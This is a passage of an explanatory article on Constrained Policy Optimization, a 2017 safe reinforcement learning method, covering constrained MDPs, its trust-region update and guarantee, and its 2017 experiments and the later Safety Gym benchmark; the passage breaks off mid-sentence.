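# Constrained Policy Optimization: the 2017 BAIR Blog post and what became of its method

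## The problem the post addressed: safety as a limit on cost

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is an algorithm that trains a neural network by trial and error while trying to keep its unsafe behavior below a set limit at every step of training. Joshua Achiam, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in 2017 in a post on the blog of Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), the university's AI laboratory. The post presented a paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization*, that Achiam had written with David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel. They put it online in May 2017 and published it that August at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Sydney. The paper describes CPO as the first general-purpose method for training neural networks this way that guarantees each successive version of the network nearly meets its safety constraints.

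### Trial and error, and what the errors cost

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a reward signal. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores how good or bad the situation now is. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. As Achiam (2021) explains in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, the agent's goal is to maximize its return, the total reward over many steps. When a run has no fixed end, researchers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, once for every step of delay:

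$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs the policy might produce. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight, which keeps the infinite sum finite. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. During training, the agent acts for a while under its current policy, then an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to a high return more likely, and the cycle repeats. The partly trained policy therefore produces the data for its own training. An agent has no data about hitting walls until it hits one, and the usual algorithms do not prevent it from doing so.

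Achiam and his coauthors were concerned that this freedom could cause physical harm. Their example was an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product in a factory. Some of the movements it tries could damage the arm or the plant around it, or hurt people working nearby. This can happen during training even if the final policy is safe. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm along the way.

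Most researchers avoid the problem by training in simulators, where a broken arm does no real damage. In a 2019 OpenAI study, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei predicted that training would move into the real world because good simulators are hard to build for very complex systems and for anything that involves people.

The meaning of "safe" is debatable here. In 2012 work with Teodor Moldovan, Abbeel treated an agent as safe if it could always return to the states it had visited, so that every mistake was reversible. Ray and colleagues thought this was a fair rule of thumb for some robots but useless for many other systems, because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. A welding robot, for example, could hardly work under this rule. CPO instead relies on a person to specify what counts as harm and how much of it is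 tolerable.

### Costs, limits and the feasible policies

The mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, for which the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the reward for each transition, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the probabilities of starting in each state. A CMDP adds cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_m$ and limits $d_1, \dots, d_m$. A cost function assigns a number to every step, exactly as the reward does, and the expected discounted total of cost $i$ under a policy is $J_{C_i}(\pi)$. The feasible policies are those that respect every limit:

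$$\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{for every } i\}$$

The task is to find the policy with the highest return $J(\pi)$ within that set. For the factory arm, the reward might count finished assemblies, while one cost function might equal 1 on every step that brings the gripper too close to a person and 0 on all others. The designer doesn't have to decide how many assemblies a near miss is worth. Policies that keep cost below the limit are compared only by their return. Ray and colleagues consider this the natural way to express a safety requirement, because past some point reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer.

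Altman's theory included a way to solve problems whose states and actions are few enough to list and whose transition probabilities are known. In these problems, the return and the costs are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so linear programming can find the best feasible policy. A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states to list, and the agent is not given the transition probabilities.

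Several groups had tried to apply constraints to policies with adjustable parameters, and Achiam and colleagues described the shortcomings of each method. Uchibe and Doya (2007) corrected the direction of each update only after a constraint had become active, which did not prevent a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place. Bou Ammar and coauthors (2015) had a theoretically grounded method, but it solved a computationally demanding optimization problem in every update and assumed that the constraints were linear in the policy's parameters, which ruled it out for neural networks. Chow and coauthors (2015) learned the trade-off between return and risk during training. Their method converges to a policy that meets the constraints but doesn't guarantee that earlier policies meet them, which matters for a factory robot arm because it can do damage while it is still learning.

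### A penalty and a limit compared

The obvious shortcut is to skip the constraint and subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. A small example shows how that differs from a limit. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast route earns a return of 10 and includes 4 unsafe steps; the slow route earns 6 and includes none. (The example ignores discounting.)

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unsafe step, the fast route is worth $10 - 4\lambda$ and the slow route 6. The two are equal at $\lambda = 1$, so the robot always takes the fast route below that penalty and always takes the slow one above it. Suppose a limit of 1 expected unsafe step per run replaces the penalty. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected cost is $4p$ and its expected return is $6 + 4p$. The limit allows $p$ up to $1/4$, so the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of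 the time, for an expected return of 7 and an expected cost of 1.

No fixed penalty makes that policy the single best choice. At $\lambda = 1$ every mixture of the two routes scores 6, so the robot has no reason to settle on the one that meets the limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains the general case. The best policy in a CMDP may have to randomize, a result the post credits to Altman, whereas a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that does not. Folding the costs into the reward, even with the ideal penalty, can therefore fail to produce the best policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a realistic monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place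 between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves at each step solves the problem exactly, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards will teach the agent to do this.

According to the same 2020 post, however, engineers find it hard to persuade others to accept randomizing. If a self-driving car chooses an action at random, someone will have to explain that choice afterwards.

A more practical problem with penalties is that the critical value of 1 depends on the returns and costs of the two routes, which the robot is supposed to discover by training. Ray and colleagues argue more generally that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. A penalty that is too low gives unsafe behavior, while one that is too high can leave an agent that learns nothing. They add that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not address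 safety during training. The designer has to choose a limit too, but it is in units of unsafe events, which a safety engineer can at least discuss.

A Lagrangian method keeps the penalty and lets it move. The weight on cost, known as the multiplier, rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is under it:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

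The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier moves. In the delivery example, let the multiplier start at 0 with $\alpha = 0.1$, and let the robot always take the better route for the current multiplier. Each fast run exceeds the limit by 3 and raises the multiplier by 0.3, while each slow run is under by 1 and lowers it by 0.1. The multiplier ends up hovering around 1, with three slow runs for every fast one, which is the right proportion. This agrees with a proof by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues that if the multiplier keeps moving, long-run behavior meets the constraints and comes close to the best return. Stopping at any moment, however, may leave the agent with a policy that does neither.

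The start looks worse, because the multiplier takes four fast runs to climb past 1, and those four contain 16 unsafe steps where the limit would have allowed 4. A higher starting value would prevent this but cause more slow runs while the multiplier comes down. CPO was designed to avoid the lag altogether by computing the weight on cost from scratch at each update.

### What a limit on the average permits

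The policy that takes the fast route a quarter of the time satisfies its limit of 1 unsafe step on average, but a quarter of its runs contain 4 unsafe steps and the rest contain none. Controlling the average is sensible if each unsafe step scuffs a floor tile, but if each one risks crushing someone's hand, the people on the fast route may reasonably care about their own run.

Stricter constraints exist. Ray and colleagues list three that fit into the CMDP framework. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run's total cost reaches some level. A constraint on conditional value at risk limits the average cost over a fixed fraction of the worst runs. Per-state constraints cap the expected cost of the agent's action in each state separately, so that safe behavior in one place cannot pay for unsafe behavior in another. An almost-sure constraint goes further than the first two and limits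 the total cost of every run, with probability 1; *Saute RL* (2022) describes it as much stronger than limits on the average or on conditional value at risk. The delivery robot shows what each would cost in return:

| Requirement | Fast runs allowed | Return |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 unsafe step on average | 25% | 7 |
| Chance constraint: any unsafe step in at most 10% of runs | 10% | 6.4 |
| Conditional value at risk: at most 1 unsafe step on average in the worst 10% of runs | 2.5% | 6.1 |
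| Almost-sure: at most 1 unsafe step in every run | none | 6 |
| Per-state: expected cost below 1 in every state | none | 6 |

CPO uses the weakest requirement in the table, largely for convenience. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write that expected-cost limits are popular because expected cost has the same structure as the return, so the same methods can estimate both. Chance constraints over a whole run are hard to solve directly, and most researchers who want them use approximations.

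One such approximation uses expected cost. The probability that a run contains any unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number to 0.1 also limits the probability to at most 10%. This limit is stricter than necessary: in the example, it allows the fast route only 2.5% of the time, while the chance constraint would allow it 10% of the time. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, uses this relation to turn a chance constraint into a limit on cumulative cost. Without discounting, any policy that meets the cost limit also meets the chance constraint. Discounting can allow a small violation, which vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

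How much the averaging matters depends a good deal on the limit the designer picks. If costs are never negative, a limit of zero on the average is a ban, because the average can be zero only if no run incurs any cost. But the algorithm has to estimate that average from a finite batch of runs, and an event that happens once in ten thousand runs will usually be missing from the batch. CPO's guarantee also allows some excess over the limit.

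### Who writes the cost function

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning doubt that the cost function should be taken as given, as it has been here. The alignment problem is the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends, and in reinforcement learning it appears mostly as rewards that look correct but encourage something else. The critics argue that a constraint only moves this problem from the reward to the cost function, which is also written by hand. If the factory arm incurs a cost for touching people but none for dropping parts on them, the limit on cost does not stop it from dropping them.

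Ray, Achiam and Amodei responded to the objection in 2019. Part of their reply is speculative, but they are right that nobody has to write costs by hand. Researchers already had techniques for learning reward functions from human data, such as people's choices between two examples of behavior, and the same techniques can learn a cost function. The idea is now used in fine-tuning language models. Wachi and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that uses human feedback to balance a model's helpfulness against the harmfulness of its output.

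Ray and colleagues conjectured that separate constraints would make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and that agents would meet them more robustly. They reasoned that prohibitions should transfer better than goals, because a reward function for assembling widgets is little help in assembling anything else, while a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. They offered no experiment to support this, and Achiam's thesis repeated the passage two years later, still as conjecture.

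Later work partly supports this. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) gives a reason to keep costs separate from rewards. When several expert demonstrations share the same constraints, there may be no single reward penalty that accounts for them all, even if the reward for each task is known. Transferring constraints between tasks has been less reliable. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023), simulated robots either moved to a goal or pushed a box to one, and the experimenters applied the constraints learned from each task to the other. Constraints from moving to a goal were too lenient for pushing and led to more violations. Those from pushing were too strict for moving to a goal and reduced both cost and reward. The learned constraints reflected the task as well as safety, which separate constraints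 were supposed to prevent.

A likely remedy is to learn from several tasks at once. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) does this and also provides guarantees on the safety of the resulting policy. Its procedure repeatedly proposes a constraint and then looks for the best policy that respects it. CPO was built to solve the second step, so a designer who learns the costs from people still needs an algorithm to keep a neural network within the limits on those costs.

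## How CPO updates a policy, and what its guarantee says

At each update, CPO uses data from the current policy, $\pi_k$, to choose the next one, $\pi_{k+1}$. Ideally, it would choose the policy with the highest return among those that are close to $\pi_k$ and respect the cost limit. But measuring a candidate's cost requires running it, and an unsafe candidate would do damage during the measurement. Achiam and colleagues instead estimate the cost from the current policy's data and prove a bound on the estimate's error.

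### Estimating a cost without running the policy

The estimate relies on the advantage function. For costs, the advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the extra expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ all along. In any state, the advantages of the actions $\pi$ takes average to zero.

Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section must make two decisions. At a junction, it picks the fast road or the slow one. The fast road leads to a crowded square, which the robot either crosses, at a cost of 4 unsafe steps, or goes around at no cost. The old policy picks each option half the time, so its expected cost is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 1$ (again ignoring discounting). At the square, the expected cost is 2, so crossing has an advantage of $+2$ and going around has an advantage of $-2$. At the junction, the fast road has an advantage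 of $+1$ and the slow road has an advantage of $-1$.

Suppose a candidate policy picks the fast road 60% of the time and, when it reaches the square, crosses it 60% of the time. At the junction its average advantage is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. At the square it is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.4$, but the estimate weights this by how often the old policy reached the square, which was half its runs, so the square adds 0.2. The estimated cost is $1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4$, and the true cost is $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 4 = 1.44$. The estimate is 0.04 too low because the candidate reaches the square in 60% of runs instead of 50%, and that extra 0.1 times the average advantage of 0.4 is 0.04.

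Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 that the sum is exact if it uses the states that the new policy visits:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\rho^{\pi'}(s)$ is the (discounted) share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ under the new policy $\pi'$. There is no data on this share, but replacing $\rho^{\pi'}$ with $\rho^{\pi}$ gives an estimate that needs only data from the old runs, because the algorithm can compute how likely the new policy would be to take each recorded action.

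The replacement causes little error when the two policies are close. If the robot's candidate had moved from 50% to 51% at both decisions, the error would have been 0.0004, a hundredth of the error for a tenth of the change. This is why the update is limited to a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the old one for the estimate to be usable. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, the algorithm that CPO extends. TRPO, which doesn't involve costs, maximizes the estimated return over the policies whose average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old one is at most $\delta$. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. With $\delta = 0.01$, a policy that chose evenly between two actions everywhere could move to about 57% and 43%.

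### How wrong the estimate can be

Theorem 1 of the CPO paper limits the error for any two policies. Applied to costs (the paper's Corollary 2), it becomes:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right] + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi}}\left[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\right]$$

The left-hand term of the sum is the estimate, and the other is the most by which the true cost can exceed it. $D_{TV}$, the total variation divergence, is the amount of probability that the new policy has moved from some actions to others in state $s$, so it is 0.1 at each of the robot's two decisions. The quantity $\epsilon$ is the new policy's largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any state:

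$$\epsilon = \max_s \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\right|$$

For the robot this is 0.4, at the square. The theorem also gives a matching lower bound, which the paper uses for returns.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the example. For each state, multiplying the change in how much time the agent spends there by the average advantage there gives that state's contribution to the error. The estimate's error is the sum of these contributions divided by $1-\gamma$. No average advantage is larger than $\epsilon$, so the error is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the total change in time spent across states.

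The last step is to bound the change in state visits. In a single step, the new policy can change the distribution of the agent's next state by no more than it changes the action probabilities. That change is at most $2D_{TV}$, because probability moved from one action to another is counted twice, once as a decrease and once as an increase. The change carries over into all later steps, and with discounting its effects add up to a factor of at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The total change in visits is therefore at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $D_{TV}$ over the states the old policy visits. Multiplying this bound by $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ gives the error term.

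The paper's theoretical advance is a bound that uses the average divergence across states. The earlier bound by Schulman and colleagues used the largest divergence in any state, which is impractical to enforce, so TRPO limited the average instead as a heuristic. The new bound justified that heuristic. Peter Chen independently derived an equivalent bound at about the same time. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later used the result to bound the worst-case cost of a different algorithm.

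### From the provable update to the one that runs

The bound leads directly to an update that provably keeps the cost within the limit. It adds the largest possible error to the estimated cost and requires the sum to stay under $d$:

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] + \beta_k\sqrt{\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)} \le d$$

$\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence, which replaces $D_{TV}$ through the standard inequality $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. The update subtracts a similar penalty from the estimated return. If the first policy is feasible, every later one is too, and the return never falls. A solution always exists, because leaving the policy unchanged satisfies the constraint.

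The penalty makes policy updates very small because its coefficient $\beta_k$ equals $\sqrt{2}\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about $56{,}000\,\epsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.995$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the current policy is a full unsafe time step below its limit. An update that left the estimated cost unchanged could then have a divergence of at most 0.000003, about 1/3,000 of the 0.01 allowed in the experiments. Schulman and colleagues had already met the same problem with their own penalty. A smaller fixed penalty would allow larger updates, but *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that it is hard to find one value that works across problems, or even throughout a single training run.

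CPO therefore drops the penalties and uses a trust region:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) \le \delta$$

Now the estimated cost has to meet the limit, but the true cost can exceed it. Proposition 2 states by how much:

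$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is the guarantee behind CPO. It bounds how far the new policy's cost can exceed the limit, not how far it can rise above the previous policy's cost, so the excess does not build up from one update to the next. Proposition 1 shows that an update can lower the return by at most the same expression, with $\epsilon$ computed from reward advantages. Its proof assumes that keeping the old policy was an allowed choice, which in CPO is true only while the old policy is within its limit.

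A neural network has too many weights for a computer to solve even this problem exactly, so the code solves an approximation. It treats return and cost as linear in the change of weights $x$, and the divergence as quadratic:

$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x \le \delta$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the estimated return and cost, $c$ is the current cost minus the limit, and the matrix $H$ describes how fast the divergence grows in each direction. The solution has the form

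$$x = \frac{1}{\eta}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the step and $\lambda$ is the multiplier, the weight on cost. With a single constraint there is a formula for both numbers. (The paper's appendix states it for a trust region without the factor ½, so anyone applying it here has to double $\delta$.)

Inverting $H$ would take a lot of computation. The humanoid robot in the 2017 experiments had a policy network with about 9,000 weights, which gives $H$ about 81 million entries. Like TRPO, CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ without inverting or storing the matrix. A line search then checks the proposed step using the original estimates instead of their linear and quadratic simplifications, and shortens the step until those estimates satisfy both constraints.

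### One update, worked through

In an example policy with two weights, $g = (1,1)$, $b = (1,0)$, $\delta = 0.01$, and $H$ is the identity matrix. Raising either weight increases the return, but raising the first also increases the cost. The trust region is a circle of radius $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.141$.

Without a cost limit, the best step is $(0.1, 0.1)$, which raises the cost by 0.1. If the policy is only 0.05 under its limit, that is too much. CPO moves the first weight by 0.05, as far as the limit allows, and spends the rest of the radius on the second: $\sqrt{0.02 - 0.05^2} \approx 0.132$. The step $(0.05, 0.132)$ is the one that a penalty of about 0.62 per unit of cost would have produced, so the multiplier is 0.62. Other starting points give other multipliers:

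| Current cost | Step | Estimated change in return | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 under the limit | (0.1, 0.1) | +0.200 | 0 |
| 0.05 under | (0.05, 0.132) | +0.182 | 0.62 |
| At the limit | (0, 0.141) | +0.141 | 1 |
| 0.10 over | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 2 |
| 0.20 over | (−0.141, 0) | −0.141 | none: recovery step |

When the cost is 0.20 over the limit, the first weight would have to fall by 0.2 to meet it, but the trust region allows a decrease of at most 0.141. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the longest step it can in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. This recovery step leaves the policy about 0.06 over the limit. If the gradients haven't changed, the next update can remove the remaining excess and also improve the return.

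When the cost is 0.20 under the limit, CPO takes exactly the step that TRPO would take, because the constraint has no effect until the policy is near the boundary. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) gives this as one reason why CPO tends to overshoot its limit and oscillate around it in practice. The other reason is noise in the estimated cost advantages.

### A multiplier without a memory

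Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method they called primal-dual optimization (PDO), which takes the same kind of trust-region step but carries its multiplier over from one update to the next. They tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for the multiplier and kept 0.01, which worked better.

In the same example, PDO starts 0.05 under the limit with a multiplier of 0. It takes the full step of $(0.1, 0.1)$ and ends up 0.05 over. The multiplier then rises by $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$, so the next step is almost the same. If the gradients stayed fixed, the multiplier would take about 50 updates to reach 1, the value at which the cost stops rising, and by then the cost would be more than 3 over the limit. The size of this overshoot means little, because real gradients change along the way and a cost on a larger scale would move the multiplier faster, but the delay does matter.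 A higher learning rate shortens the delay, but the method may then overcorrect and become too cautious.

The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is over the limit, even after the cost has started to fall. It therefore peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and the cost then falls well below it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) recognized this as what control engineers call integral control, in which the correction depends on the accumulated past error. In the paper's plots of a simulated robot, the multiplier trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle, a typical sign of a badly tuned integral controller.

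CPO has no such delay. In the example, its multiplier goes from 0 to 0.62 in a single update. But the multiplier depends on one batch of data, so a bad estimate of the cost or its gradient directly affects the next step, whereas a stored multiplier averages such errors over many batches.

### Cost shaping

To allow for these errors, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin. They replaced the cost $C$ with a larger one:

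$$C^+(s,a,s') = C(s,a,s') + \Delta(s,a,s')$$

In most of their experiments, $\Delta$ was the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps (20 for the ant and humanoid robots), as predicted by a small neural network that they retrained at every iteration. Since $\Delta$ is never negative, a policy that keeps the shaped cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

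Lowering the limit would also create a margin, but shaping has the added benefit of giving the algorithm a gradient to follow before a violation occurs. A robot running toward a forbidden area normally incurs no cost until it crosses the boundary, whereas shaping makes the cost rise as the robot approaches. However, the margin depends on the predictor's accuracy, and its size isn't tied to the excess in Proposition 2.

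### How near is "near-constraint satisfaction"?

The paper's abstract promises "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The authors did not put numbers into Proposition 2, but their settings, $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, are enough to do so. The allowed excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.995}{0.005^2}\,\epsilon \approx 5{,}629\,\epsilon$$

If the cost at each step is 0 or 1, the discounted total is at most $1/(1-0.995) = 200$. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds $200/5{,}629 \approx 0.036$, every policy satisfies the bound, including one that is unsafe at every step.

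An $\epsilon$ of 0.036 is easy to exceed. If the new policy moves 7% of its probability in some state to an action that leads to one more unsafe step, $\epsilon$ is already 0.07. Larger moves are possible because the trust region limits only the average divergence. A state where the old policy spends a thousandth of its time could have a divergence of 10. No one can check $\epsilon$ during training, since it is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited.

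Most of the looseness comes from the long horizon. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the excess would be $12.7\,\epsilon$ against a largest possible cost of 10, and the bound would still rule out some policies up to an $\epsilon$ of 0.79. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) extend CPO to limits on the probability of a high total cost, and they note that their bound also loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match. At the CPO paper's settings, Proposition 2 is better read as a reason to trust the estimate for small steps than as a guarantee of safety.

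Even this bound assumes exact estimates. Tangri and Calliess point out that the CPO paper leaves out the error in estimating advantages and costs from a finite number of runs. In the humanoid experiment, a batch of 50,000 steps could contain as few as 50 runs. For the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues also had to give later costs less weight when estimating advantages, because the algorithm otherwise greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. Milosevic and colleagues write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction given unlimited data, but this overstates the guarantee, because Proposition 2 allows a policy to exceed the cost limit even when every estimate is exact.

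The limit also applies to a discounted average. With $\gamma = 0.995$, a run of 1,000 steps in which the last 400 are unsafe has a discounted cost of about 8.6, which would be within a limit of 10.

Finally, the guarantee depends on the starting policy. Proposition 2 covers only updates for which some policy in the trust region meets the limit on estimated cost. A network with random initial weights may be so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region meets it. CPO then takes recovery steps, which the proposition does not cover. The factory arm could therefore have no guarantee during the riskiest part of its training, unless engineers first find a safe policy by some other method.

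## The 2017 experiments and the 2019 benchmark that contradicted them

CPO's guarantee rules out little at realistic settings, so the case for the algorithm in 2017 rested largely on experiments. Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated robots: a point that moves around a plane, a four-legged "ant" with 8 controls, and a simple humanoid with 10. The point and the ant attempted two tasks, Circle and Gather, while the humanoid attempted only Circle.

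### Two tasks with one limit each

In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to keep to a narrow strip through the middle of it. For an agent at position $(x, y)$ with velocity $v$, the reward and cost at each step are

$$R = \frac{v\cdot(-y,\,x)}{1+\left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-r\right|}, \qquad C = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |x| > x_{\text{lim}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

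The numerator is large when the agent moves fast counterclockwise, and the denominator shrinks the reward as the agent strays from the circle of radius $r$. For the ant, $r = 10$ and $x_{\text{lim}} = 3$, so an ant running steady laps would spend about 81% of its time outside the strip and incur a discounted cost near 150, against a limit of 10. The strip has no physical walls, so the agent can learn where it ends only from the cost. The best safe path follows straight lines along the edges of the strip, which leaves little room for error.

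In Gather, the agent gets a reward of 10 for each apple and a cost of 1 for each bomb it collects. The point robot had 15 steps to find two apples among eight bombs, with a cost limit of 0.1, or roughly one bomb in ten runs. The ant had 500 steps, eight apples and eight bombs. Falling over ended the ant's run and reduced its reward by 10.

| Environment | Cost limit | Maximum steps per run | Runs per batch | Seeds |
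|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | about 3,300 | 5 |
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | about 770–1,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 200 or more | 10 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 200 or more | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50 or more | 10 |

(A seed is one complete repetition of training with different random numbers.)

TRPO, which ignores cost, was included to test whether the tasks were safe by default, and its policies broke the limits. The main comparison was with PDO, the Lagrangian method, which ran with the same settings as CPO.

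### What the 2017 runs showed

CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five environments and kept it there. In the two point environments it followed the limit almost exactly. PDO usually met the limit by the end of training, but before then it often let the cost rise too high or pushed it too low. The clearest case was Ant-Circle, where PDO's cost was acceptable until about iteration 350. The ant then learned to run, which required a much higher multiplier, and the cost spiked before the multiplier had risen enough. CPO's better control of cost did not reduce its return.

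PDO's multiplier started at 0 by default, but in the point environments Achiam and colleagues also tried starting it at 1,000. The higher value kept the robot within its limit but could substantially reduce the return. They argued that a high starting value would not be enough in general, because the multiplier falls over time and the agent may then learn something dangerous, as the ant did.

The 2017 experiments also compared CPO with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of cost in Ant-Circle. With a penalty of 1, the ant maximized its reward but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. There may well be a good value between 1 and 5, but finding it would have required more training runs.

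Except in Point-Gather, which used no cost shaping, the published curves show the shaped cost, which adds the predicted risk of future violations to the true cost. This is a fair way to judge whether each algorithm satisfied the constraint it was given. It is also conservative for CPO, since the true cost can only be lower. But it may overstate PDO's failures, because the shaped cost can spike above the limit without the true cost exceeding it.

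Achiam and colleagues did plot the true cost in a separate test of CPO with and without shaping, on Ant-Circle and Ant-Gather. CPO came close to meeting the limit without shaping, and shaping removed nearly all of the excess. In Ant-Gather, the added risk had a weight of only 0.01, so the shaped cost was nearly the same as the true cost.

The curves are also averages over seeds, so a curve at the limit can hide some training runs above it and others below. The paper gives no numerical totals for violations. Ray and colleagues later observed that researchers at this time compared such curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes.

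Researchers outside Berkeley reached a similar verdict on PDO, however. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) says that the Lagrangian method is easy to implement but prone to violating constraints during training, so it may be unsuitable where safety during training is crucial.

### Safety Gym

CPO's first author, Achiam, later challenged the 2017 result. On November 21, 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments he had built there with Alex Ray and Dario Amodei. It has three robots: Point, which can turn and drive; Car, which steers with two independent wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve controls. Each robot has three tasks. In Goal, it moves to a series of marked positions; in Button, it presses a series of highlighted buttons; and in Push, it pushes a box to a series of positions.

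Obstacles make the tasks dangerous. Depending on the environment, the robot may have to avoid forbidden areas on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons or moving objects called gremlins. Each step with any unsafe contact costs 1. Every combination of robot and task comes in a version with some obstacles and a version crowded with them, which makes 18 constrained environments. (Nine more have no obstacles and are for debugging.)

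Safety Gym changes the layout at random at the start of every episode, so an agent has to recognize hazards from its sensors in layouts it has never seen. In Circle, an agent can simply learn where the forbidden zone is, because the zone never moves.

Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds per environment. Besides CPO, they tested TRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO. They ran both TRPO and PPO in two versions, one without constraints and one with a Lagrangian multiplier. TRPO-Lagrangian is close in design to the PDO of 2017.

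To compare results across environments, they divided each measurement by the corresponding result for unconstrained PPO:

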